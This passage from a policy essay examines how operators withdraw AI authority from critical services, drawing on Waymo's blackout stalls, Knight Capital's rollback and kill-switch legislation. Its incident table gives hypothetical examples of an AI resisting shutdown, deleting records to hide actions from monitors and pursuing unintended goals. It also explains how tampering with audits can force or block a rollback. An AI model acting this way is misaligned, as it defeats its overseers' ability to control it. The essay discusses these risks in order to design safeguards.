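One rollback could also trigger another. If a control room falls behind after a rollback, crews may postpone repairs and leave lines out of service, so that more power flows through the neighbouring region. The neighbour's AI is then working in grid conditions unlike those its operator tested it in, so it makes more mistakes and breaches its own rollback threshold.

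Let g be the average number of further rollbacks that each rollback causes. If g is below 1, the expected total from one initial rollback is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

With g at 0.5, the total is two. At 0.9 it is ten, and at 1 or more the rollbacks could continue until no AI has any authority left. In Virginia in 2026, the second wave was 37% as large as the first, and the sequence then stopped. In Spain, the three main losses grew from 355 to 727 to 928 MW. The formula is only a rough guide because g would change as the system came under more strain. Nobody appears to have measured g for AI rollbacks, but an operator can still try to reduce it, for instance by keeping one room's backlog from spreading to the neighbouring room.

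### When everyone asks for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there. Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

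Waymo (2026), a filing with the California regulator, reports that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. For the first few hours, they had no notable trouble with the dark traffic lights. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose well above their usual level and the answers took longer to arrive. Some cars waited at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

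Over the whole period, Waymo recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Some of these stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the remaining cars. These figures come from Waymo, which argued that the event raised no safety issue for the regulator to address. Fortune (2025), however, reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers swerved around them.

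A basic queueing formula helps explain how a service can seem fine for hours and then fail quickly. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute, and a support team, working as a single unit, can answer μ a minute. The average time until a car gets its answer is

1/(μ − λ) minutes, as long as λ is less than μ

If the team can answer ten requests a minute and receives five, the average time from request to answer is 12 seconds. It rises to one minute at nine requests a minute and to ten minutes at 9.9. Above ten, the queue keeps growing. These figures are invented because Waymo's filing does not give the size of its team or the number of requests.

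Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some of the cars were also blocking others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the support system treats each car as a separate problem.

The same weakness affects a partial rollback. Suppose the control room's AI normally passes 30 of its 300 daily requests, or 10%, to the controllers. After a storm, 900 requests arrive and the AI flags 40% of them as unusual, so it passes on 360. Requests have tripled, but the controllers have 12 times as many to check. Even thirteen controllers can check only 312. Managers who sized the team for an ordinary day would not discover the shortfall until after the storm.

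Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, which gives its cars more information and reduces how often they ask for help. This shortens the queue of requests by letting the cars decide more for themselves. That may be reasonable when they are handling the lights well, as Waymo says they did in the vast majority of cases, but it would be dangerous after an audit had found the AI's judgement unsound.

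### Restoring the wrong state

On 1 August 2012, the American brokerage Knight Capital lost over $460 million because of a fault that lasted about 45 minutes, and an attempted rollback made it worse. The main account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American securities markets.

Knight was preparing its trading software for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. It reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no setting on an order. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work.

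When the market opened, the seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. This function used to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the shares and did not retest Power Peg. The server therefore kept sending orders without limit. In response to 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

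Staff had no procedure for such an incident and tried to find the cause while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old function, Power Peg, was still on those servers, and incoming orders still carried the flag that triggered it. The rollback had seemed safe, but it started Power Peg there as well, and the losses grew.

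The earlier software had been harmless only because nothing was sending it that flag. The state to be restored therefore includes the data and instructions the system will receive, as well as the software. In the British air traffic failure, by contrast, an older version would have handled the troublesome flight plan. Staff in both cases had no reliable way to know that day whether rolling back would help.

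The control room could make Knight's mistake without changing any software. Suppose it restores its permissions and routing rules from a year ago, but the company has since renumbered some of its lines, and crews now use the new numbers in their requests. A controller could approve work on one line and disconnect another. To prevent this, the operator has to test the old arrangement with current requests, delete functions it no longer uses, and try the rollback on one part of the system first. These steps take time, so the operator should do most of the testing before an emergency.

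Knight's case also strongly supports automatic triggers. Before the market opened, its system sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another part of the business. A similar rule here could have blocked new orders while staff looked for the fault, which would have been much safer than experimenting on live servers.

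### Setting off a rollback on purpose

An attacker could disrupt a service without taking over its AI, by making the AI seem faulty and so triggering a rollback. They could falsify audit results, delete records or feed the AI strange requests until it made mistakes.

Several sensible precautions make it easier for an attacker to trigger a rollback. In the control room, missing records count towards the six errors that trigger one, and a sound AI already produces about two errors in each sample of 200. If an attacker secretly deleted 42 of the week's 2,100 records, the auditors would count about six errors on average, and the chance of a rollback would be slightly better than even. Deleting 84 would raise it to about 94%. The attacker would not need to know which decisions the auditors had chosen. Zagarella's proposal to treat every result in an altered audit record as a failure has a similar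 weakness, because one detectable alteration would be enough.

An attacker can also choose when the rollback happens. Suppose a false rollback does 10 units of harm on an ordinary day and 500 during a severe storm, and there are five storm days a year. False alarms at random times would do about 17 units of harm each on average, but an attacker who waits for a storm would do 500. An operator who uses the average to set the rollback threshold would underestimate the harm from such an attack by a factor of about 30.

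Making rollback harder to trigger is a poor defence, because an attacker may instead want to keep a faulty AI in charge. If two separate audits both had to find a breach, someone who controlled one of them could no longer force a rollback but could always prevent one. If either audit were enough, that person could force a rollback but not prevent one.

Requiring two audits out of three to find a breach before a rollback starts protects against both. If each audit is as accurate as the existing weekly one, and their errors are independent, this rule will catch a 4% error rate about 91% of the time instead of 81%, and will produce a false alarm about once in 25 years. Someone who controls one audit can't start a rollback alone, or block one if the other two find a breach. But three full audits take about 200 hours of skilled work a week instead of 67. They also add little protection if all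 three depend on the same records.

A cheaper defence is to give the backup copy of the records separate passwords and administrators. If the copies differ, the AI could be limited to routine requests for the few hours it takes to compare them, though a faulty AI would still be handling those requests. The operator should not wait for the comparison if independent evidence, such as a crew's report of a dangerous approval, points to a serious fault.

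### Making a rollback less abrupt

Engineers can reduce most of these dangers, but nearly every remedy leaves a suspect AI in charge for longer.

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | What it costs in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Staggered withdrawal | Many handovers at the same moment | The last sites keep a suspect AI for hours or days |
| Tolerance of brief disturbances | Rollbacks caused by a passing fault or an unlucky sample | The operator acts only after a breach has lasted or a second check has confirmed it |
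| A limit on simultaneous rollbacks | More rollbacks than the available people can handle | Sites over the limit may wait for weeks |
| Regional separation | One fault or attack spreading everywhere | Evidence about each model builds up more slowly |
| Safe hold before handover | Hasty decisions by people who don't yet understand the situation | The AI stops immediately, but the work waits |

#### Staggered withdrawal

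Staggering means withdrawing the AI's authority at one site or group of sites at a time. Suppose ten control rooms run the same faulty AI, and each has enough controllers of its own. If all ten roll back at once, the whole region goes two hours without a routine approval. If one rolls back every two hours, only one room is handing over at any time, but the last room waits 18 hours. An AI with a 4% error rate makes about one bad approval every two hours in each room, so the delay would allow about 45 bad approvals across the ten rooms.

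The operator can reduce that number by starting with the room where mistakes would be most dangerous, and by immediately taking the riskiest requests away from the AI in the other rooms. It can also pause the sequence if an early handover goes badly, which would have helped at Knight.

Restoration should also be staggered. NERC recommends that grid operators agree in advance how quickly large sites may reconnect, because a sudden return of demand can unbalance the grid as much as a sudden loss. In San Francisco, Waymo told its cars to park and then brought them back to their depots in phases to avoid adding to the traffic, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. A control room with 1,680 postponed jobs should not let a restored AI approve them all on its first day, because the crews might take more lines out of service than the grid can spare. Bringing an AI back gradually does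 not reduce protection, but it prolongs the backlog.

#### Tolerance of brief disturbances

Ride-through means that equipment stays connected during a short disturbance. After the Iberian blackout, the expert panel recommended checking that plants' protection settings do not disconnect them during brief voltage spikes, and requiring small solar installations to stay connected through high voltage. A change on the grid's side could also help in Virginia. NERC advises utilities to consider data centres' counting rules when deciding how often and how quickly to try reconnecting a damaged line.

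The equivalent in an audit is to confirm a breach before acting on it. If auditors found six or more errors, they could immediately check another 200 decisions and withdraw the AI only if they again found six or more. This would reduce false rollbacks from about one every 62 weeks to about one every 74 years. Ten auditors could finish the second check in one shift, during which a faulty AI would make three or four more bad approvals. The larger drawback is that the chance of catching a 4% error rate in any week would fall from 81% to 66%.

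That may be a good trade for ordinary errors, but not for breaches that can't be tolerated at all, such as switching a line without permission. Short breaches should be recorded even when they are tolerated. The panel recommended that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before a crisis.

#### A limit on simultaneous rollbacks

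The ten control rooms that share a relief team of six could agree that no more than two may hand over fully at once. This would keep the team from having to cover too many rooms at the same time, and it works well for unrelated false alarms.

The limit works badly for a fault that all ten rooms share. If each rollback lasts four weeks, the last two rooms would have to wait 16 weeks while using an AI that their own auditors had found unfit. The limit needs a second rule for the rooms that are waiting. They might cut the AI back to routine requests and postpone enough maintenance for their own ten controllers to check the rest. If even that would be unsafe, the operators need a larger relief team.

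Somebody also has to decide which rooms go first, and a room should not be able to claim one of the two places by reporting its breach early. A regulator could rank the rooms by the harm a faulty approval might do. No ranking will help if a model becomes unavailable to all its users at once. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models made that possibility less hypothetical.

#### Regional separation

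Separation limits how far a failure can spread. When Spain and Portugal lost their connections to France, the rest of the European grid had no significant disturbance, apart from a small area of southern France. The separation also left the two countries without outside support during the collapse, though operators later used power from France and Morocco to help restart the Spanish grid.

Control rooms would be less likely to breach their thresholds together if they used different AI models, kept audit records in different places and installed updates in one region before another. But they could still fail together if they relied on the same equipment. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, notes that many Spanish renewable plants reached the grid through shared substations owned by third parties, and overvoltage protection disconnected those substations during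 the collapse. Two control rooms with different AI models could similarly depend on one company's computers.

Using different models in different rooms makes faults slower to detect. If ten rooms share a model and each checks 200 decisions a week, they can gather 30,000 checks in 15 weeks, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000. If five rooms use one model and five use another, each group needs 30 weeks. Operators can share their findings, but results from one model are weak evidence about the faults of another.

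#### When a safe hold is better than an immediate handover

A safe hold is better than an immediate handover if the system is stable when nothing changes, the waiting work is not urgent, and people are likely to make serious mistakes if they take over at once.

Suppose n requests would arrive during a hold and delaying each one does harm w. Let e₀ be the number of bad approvals controllers would make if they started on those requests immediately, e₁ the number they would make after taking time to catch up, and D the harm from a bad approval. The hold is better if

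n × w < (e₀ − e₁) × D

The control room receives about 25 requests in two hours. If starting immediately would lead to five bad approvals instead of one, the hold is worthwhile as long as a bad approval is more than about six times as harmful as a two-hour delay. That is easily true of routine maintenance, but not of a request to restore power to a hospital, so urgent requests should go straight to the most experienced controller on duty.

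The hold also has to end before the queue reaches its limit. On an ordinary day there is plenty of time, but in the earlier storm example the queue fills shortly before a controller understands the grid, so neither a hold nor an immediate handover is safe. The least bad choice may be to leave the AI in charge of a narrow class of urgent requests, under hard limits enforced by separate software, while controllers catch up.

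Whether a hold is safe depends on the surroundings. One driverless car that stops on a quiet street may be safe, but dozens stopped at dark intersections can obstruct a fire engine. Parking out of traffic is a better hold, but the car needs to keep some authority to drive itself there. An operator that removes every permission at once may therefore leave the system unable to reach a state where it can safely stop.

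## What does the law require, and who may order a suspension?

An operator can stagger a rollback, or leave a few urgent requests with the AI, only if it controls when the AI stops. The law might require the control room's managers to withdraw their AI. It might also let an official who doesn't know about the control room order the company that supplies the model to stop providing it, and the managers could then lose control of the timing.

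The table compares the main rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026. M-25-21 is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees U.S. federal agencies.

| Rule | Status | Does it require the ability to stop the AI? | Does it require a working fallback? | Does anything happen automatically? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Adopted, but these duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | No, backup plans are only one option | No, a company or regulator must first judge that there is a problem |
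| M-25-21 | In force for U.S. federal agencies | Yes, agencies must stop using non-compliant high-impact AI | Only a fail-safe, where practicable | Partly, because a deadline applied, but agencies judge their own compliance |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in a House committee | Yes | No, officials must only consider backups when they write the rules | No, an official decides |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Bill blocked from fast passage in the Senate | Yes | Its sponsor described none | No, the company decides |
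| California's recommendations | Not enacted | Yes, through a state power to order a shutdown | They call for containment plans, which are not the same thing | No, an official would decide |

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in supplying electricity, so the control room's AI would probably count as high-risk.

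Article 14 requires companies to design such systems so that people can oversee them. The people in charge must be able to disregard or reverse the AI's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. In the control room, that state would be a safe hold, which could last about 14 hours.

Article 15 requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to faults. It allows, but does not require, companies to achieve this through backup or fail-safe plans. A backup can be a second copy of the same software, as it was at NATS.

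Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider, usually the developer, that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that normal use may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National regulators can also order a company to fix a dangerous system or take it off the market.

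Article 26 comes closest to authority rollback, because the operator must suspend the system once it has reason to believe there is a danger. But the Act sets no error rate that triggers this duty. If auditors found six errors in 200 decisions, managers could still argue that the sample was unlucky. The operator could prevent this argument by stating in its own procedures that breaching an audit threshold counts as a reason to suspend.

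The Act does not require the operator to be able to keep up with the work while an AI is suspended. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but one well-trained manager can stop an AI without having anyone to do its work. A control room with ten controllers could therefore comply with the Act and still fall behind during a suspension.

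Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, the date is 2 August 2028.

### U.S. federal agencies

OMB memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires U.S. federal agencies to follow minimum practices for high-impact AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing the system before use, monitoring it afterwards and training the staff who oversee it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply, and they must stop using high-impact AI that does not follow the practices.

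M-25-21, like American banking law, makes stopping the default unless someone grants an exception. But it lets an agency's own chief AI officer waive a practice for a particular system without a second agency's agreement. The officer must find in writing that following the practice would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

The second ground rewards agencies for neglecting their staffing. A federal agency that ran the control room with six controllers would have an excellent argument that it could not manage without the AI for a while, whereas one with thirteen would struggle to make that case.

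The memorandum also calls for a fail-safe that limits serious harm, where practicable. An AI that simply stops might satisfy this, even if work then piles up.

The deadline has passed, but this doesn't show that any agency switched anything off, because an agency could instead have brought its systems into line, waived a practice, or decided that a system was not high-impact after all. Only a count of each outcome would show whether the duty to stop has had much effect.

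### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on 3 January; otherwise, it will have to be reintroduced.

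#### Who is covered

The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets one test for the AI and another for the company. The computing power used to develop the AI must have cost more than $100 million at market prices. The company must offer the AI to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Officials would update both definitions every year.

Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a powerful model released this March, because the model earned nothing last year. Officials could fix this when they update the definitions. The control room would not be a covered company, since it uses the AI but doesn't sell it.

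Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop the AI from answering requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut it down. The bill does not expressly require them to practise doing so. A technical defect would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it, so a company that discovered during an emergency that its shutdown control didn't work could avoid a penalty by fixing it the following week.

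#### What counts as an incident

The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The bill defines four kinds, shown here with invented examples from the control room.

| Covered incident | Example |
|---|---|
| The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut down | It opens a second connection to the switches after a manager tells it to stop |
| Its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage | Its approvals black out a city for a day |
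| It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | It deletes the record of a switch it has made |
| It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | It refuses urgent repairs to improve its score for keeping lines in service |

An ordinary rise in errors would probably not qualify. At a 4% error rate, the AI would make about 12 bad approvals a day, but it would be doing its job badly rather than pursuing a different goal. The government would have to wait until the damage reached the figures in the second row. Those figures are fixed in advance, like an audit threshold, but they measure harm that has already happened, which was also the weakness of bank capital as a trigger.

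The definitions also exclude incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The sponsors cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Broadband Breakfast points out began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue over whether the exclusion covers that attack, because the bill describes red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one.

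#### Who decides, and what they can order

The Secretary of Homeland Security "may" order the company to act after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary would work through CISA and would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the government would get no direct access to the company's servers. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

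The trigger therefore depends on an official deciding that an incident happened and then choosing to act. Even ten deaths would not oblige the Secretary to issue an order. Banking law, by contrast, requires some action in most cases.

An order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, so it need not begin with a full shutdown. Officials writing the detailed rules must also consider requiring companies to be able to respond in stages. The bill lists slowing the AI down, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it and shutting it down, in language that echoes *Deployment corrections*. It also mentions moving operations that depend on the AI to "a backup system or an earlier version".

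Moving to an earlier version would only roll back the model. A backup system might be a team of people, but the bill does not specify one or require anyone to test it. Officials could consider a backup system, reject it and still comply with the law.

The bill likewise requires officials to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but the emergency clause doesn't repeat that duty. A Secretary deciding whether to shut down a model in an emergency would have to weigh how serious the incident was, but would have no express duty to find out which control rooms used the model. A sensible official might ask anyway, to judge whether the order was proportionate. After issuing the order, the government would leave it to the company to warn its users "to the extent practicable".

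#### The appeal

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force throughout. If the Secretary does not answer, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

Keeping the order in force during an appeal makes sense, because an AI that has resisted one attempt to shut it down should not get another week to prepare for the next. But the reconsideration could take seven days, and the control room with ten controllers would reach its limit in three days. The control room could not ask for reconsideration itself, because the bill gives that right only to the company that received the order.

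The rule on unanswered requests is the most automatic part of the bill. An official must first decide to turn the AI off, but it then stays off if another official does nothing.

### Other proposals

Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced AI model sold in the United States to have a kill switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the AI company, not the government, would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that any one senator can stop, and Rand Paul, another Republican, objected. A day earlier, Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) reported that Congress had no timetable for voting on this or other Senate AI bills.

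One advantage of leaving the decision to the company is that the developer will often understand a fault before any official does. But the company also loses money when it stops. Kennedy's bill would ensure that the company could keep a promise to stop, but it wouldn't make the company more likely to keep that promise.

The FRONTIER Act would cover the development of AI as well as its use. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". On 19 November, three House members outlined the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency powers over models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

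California's governor issued an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026. Such an order directs state agencies, so a general power to shut down private companies' models would normally require a statute. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article on a trade website, describes recommendations that the state released on 18 November. They call for independent safety testing, verified plans for containing a dangerous model and authority to order an immediate shutdown. The recommendations had no legal force in December, since the governor-elect had promised to work on them with the legislature from January 2027.

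Bureau of AI usefully points out that both the California recommendations and the SAFE AI Act use phrases such as "emergency" and "serious and immediate danger", which officials must judge rather than measure. The published summaries do not specify what evidence would meet these standards, so an official would have to work that out under pressure. With a numerical threshold, companies and operators would know what to prepare for, though some cases would still require judgement.

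In the UK, legislators rejected an amendment on emergency powers over AI, so it places no duty on anyone.

The accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 does not legally require a fallback either. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Democrats will control Congress from January, which may make binding rules more likely, though Trump has opposed measures that could slow the industry. CISA's guidance on AI in industrial control systems comes closer to requiring a fallback, but it is also voluntary.

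### The arguments for and against a kill switch

Supporters of requiring a kill switch start from the concern that no law ensures a developer can stop its own model, even when the model causes serious harm. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI makes this point in *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), published by Ted Lieu's office. It would be better to find out before an emergency whether a model can be stopped, and a legal duty gives companies a reason to build the controls while they are still designing the system.

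Some supporters also expect the duty to help the industry. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares it to the brakes that allow cars to go fast, and predicts that developers who can stop their AI will win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of managers choosing a supplier for a control room, but they would also want to know how often the supplier or the government was likely to stop the AI.

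Ted Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut AI down. This result doesn't show how many people would accept a power cut if a shutdown caused one.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, argues that a government order is very unlikely to stop a cyberattack. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as enough and stop competing on safety. This could hurt the control room if its supplier built only the required switch, which turns everything off, and never developed a way to withdraw the AI gradually.

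Paul objected to the breadth of Kennedy's bill, asking whether doctors would need a kill switch for software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill largely avoids this problem by covering only very large models and companies. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) reports that Paul also wanted Congress to hear from people in the industry first. Kennedy rejected Paul's proposal for a committee to study the risks, saying it would cause more delay.

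A technical objection is that stopping one model may not stop an AI agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that an agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that instructs the model and connects it to other systems. If one company's model goes offline, the harness can send the same task to another company's. Nguyen concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops.

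That may be true of an agent loose on the internet, but control room managers have an easier job. They need the switches to reject the harness's commands, and they don't have to find every copy of it to do that. A software gate and cancelled credentials can block the commands whichever model issues them. This is a good reason to put some of the legal duty on operators, who control the equipment, as well as on developers.

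#### Dependence on a few suppliers

The House bill spares small companies by setting a high revenue threshold. An emergency order would therefore fall on the largest suppliers, whose models are likely to have the most organisations depending on them. An order meant for one dangerous model could force control rooms, hospitals and banks to all roll back at once, even if they had seen nothing wrong with their own AI.

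Switching models, as in Nguyen's example, could be a partial remedy. If the control room's software can use models from two suppliers, an order against one need not stop the work. But the operator would have to audit the second model on real requests before relying on it, and both suppliers might use the same data centre. The room would still need enough controllers in case both models became unavailable. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises questions about continuity for businesses that use these models.

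There is still a case for a kill switch despite these concerns, because a model that is actively resisting control may have to be stopped even if hospitals depend on it. But an official needs to know which organisations depend on the model, and they need to prepare before an order arrives.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers lost access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because the U.S. Department of Commerce had ordered export controls on both. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which allowed the model to find weaknesses in software and demonstrate how to exploit them.

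The controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Ted Lieu's office describes the department as having used an export law to shut the models down, which was the result, though the legal restriction was narrower.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the controls took effect on 12 June, the department lifted them on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. If the control room had been relying on one of these models when the controls took effect, it would have lost access for 19 days. Passing a 72-hour test would have covered only the first three of those days. With ten controllers, the crews would have had to postpone 1,140 requests to keep the queue from growing.

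The suspension was also unrelated to how well the models did their customers' work. The control room's managers would have lost their AI even if it had an error rate of 1% and had passed every audit, because someone had found a way to make the same model do something dangerous elsewhere. An operator's own audit results therefore aren't enough to estimate how often people will need to take over.

Roll Call reports why access stopped, but not how dependent organisations coped. The episode is good evidence that a widely available model can become unavailable for weeks, but it provides little evidence about the damage this causes. Some customers may have switched to another model within an hour, while others may have had no alternative. A regulator could learn a lot by asking critical services whether they used the two models, how long their work was disrupted and who did it in the meantime.

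The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have handled the case better, although its sponsors say it addresses the problem. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is not clearly one of the four incidents the Act covers, so the Secretary of Homeland Security might have had no power to issue an order. The Department of Commerce could have used export controls again.

More precise controls would have helped. The House bill would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, which is useful when the danger comes from a few users. To apply a rule based on nationality, Anthropic would have needed to verify its users beforehand. A control room could arrange this verification by registering the few staff accounts that use the AI with its supplier, which could then keep them open if the law allowed it.

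### Developers can stop a model, but operators must keep the service running

A developer can withdraw a model from thousands of customers at once, usually without being able to see how this will affect their work. The control room's managers know the length of the queue and how many controllers are on shift, but they can't keep a model running after its developer has switched it off. The American bills deal mainly with the developer. The EU AI Act also places duties on operators, but it doesn't require them to keep the service running.

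Duties to keep a service running are more common in laws about particular industries. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for example, requires banks and other financial firms to have exit plans for outside technology that supports critical functions. They must test these plans and identify alternatives, so that they can leave a supplier without disrupting their business. The alternative can be another supplier's software, so the law doesn't require a human-runnable state. But it makes the firm, not the supplier, responsible for managing without the technology.

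A similar duty for AI would also help the official deciding on a suspension. Suppose 40 control rooms use the same model, and their operators have told the regulator how long each room can work without it. In 25 rooms, people can take over completely. The other 15 have ten controllers each and can work without the model for three days. If the model's error rate rises to 4%, it will make about 480 bad approvals a day across the 40 rooms.

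The regulator could stop the AI immediately in the 25 rooms that can manage without it. In the other 15, the regulator could leave the AI with 60 routine requests a day and give the remaining 240 to the controllers. If routine requests have the same error rate as the rest, bad approvals would fall to about 36 a day, and no queue would grow. The regulator could then set a deadline for the 15 rooms to find more staff.

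This would work for a model that had become less accurate. If the model had hidden its actions or resisted a shutdown, leaving it with even 60 requests could be too dangerous, and the regulator might have to stop it everywhere at once. The 15 rooms would then have three days to find more controllers or persuade the crews to postpone some of their work.
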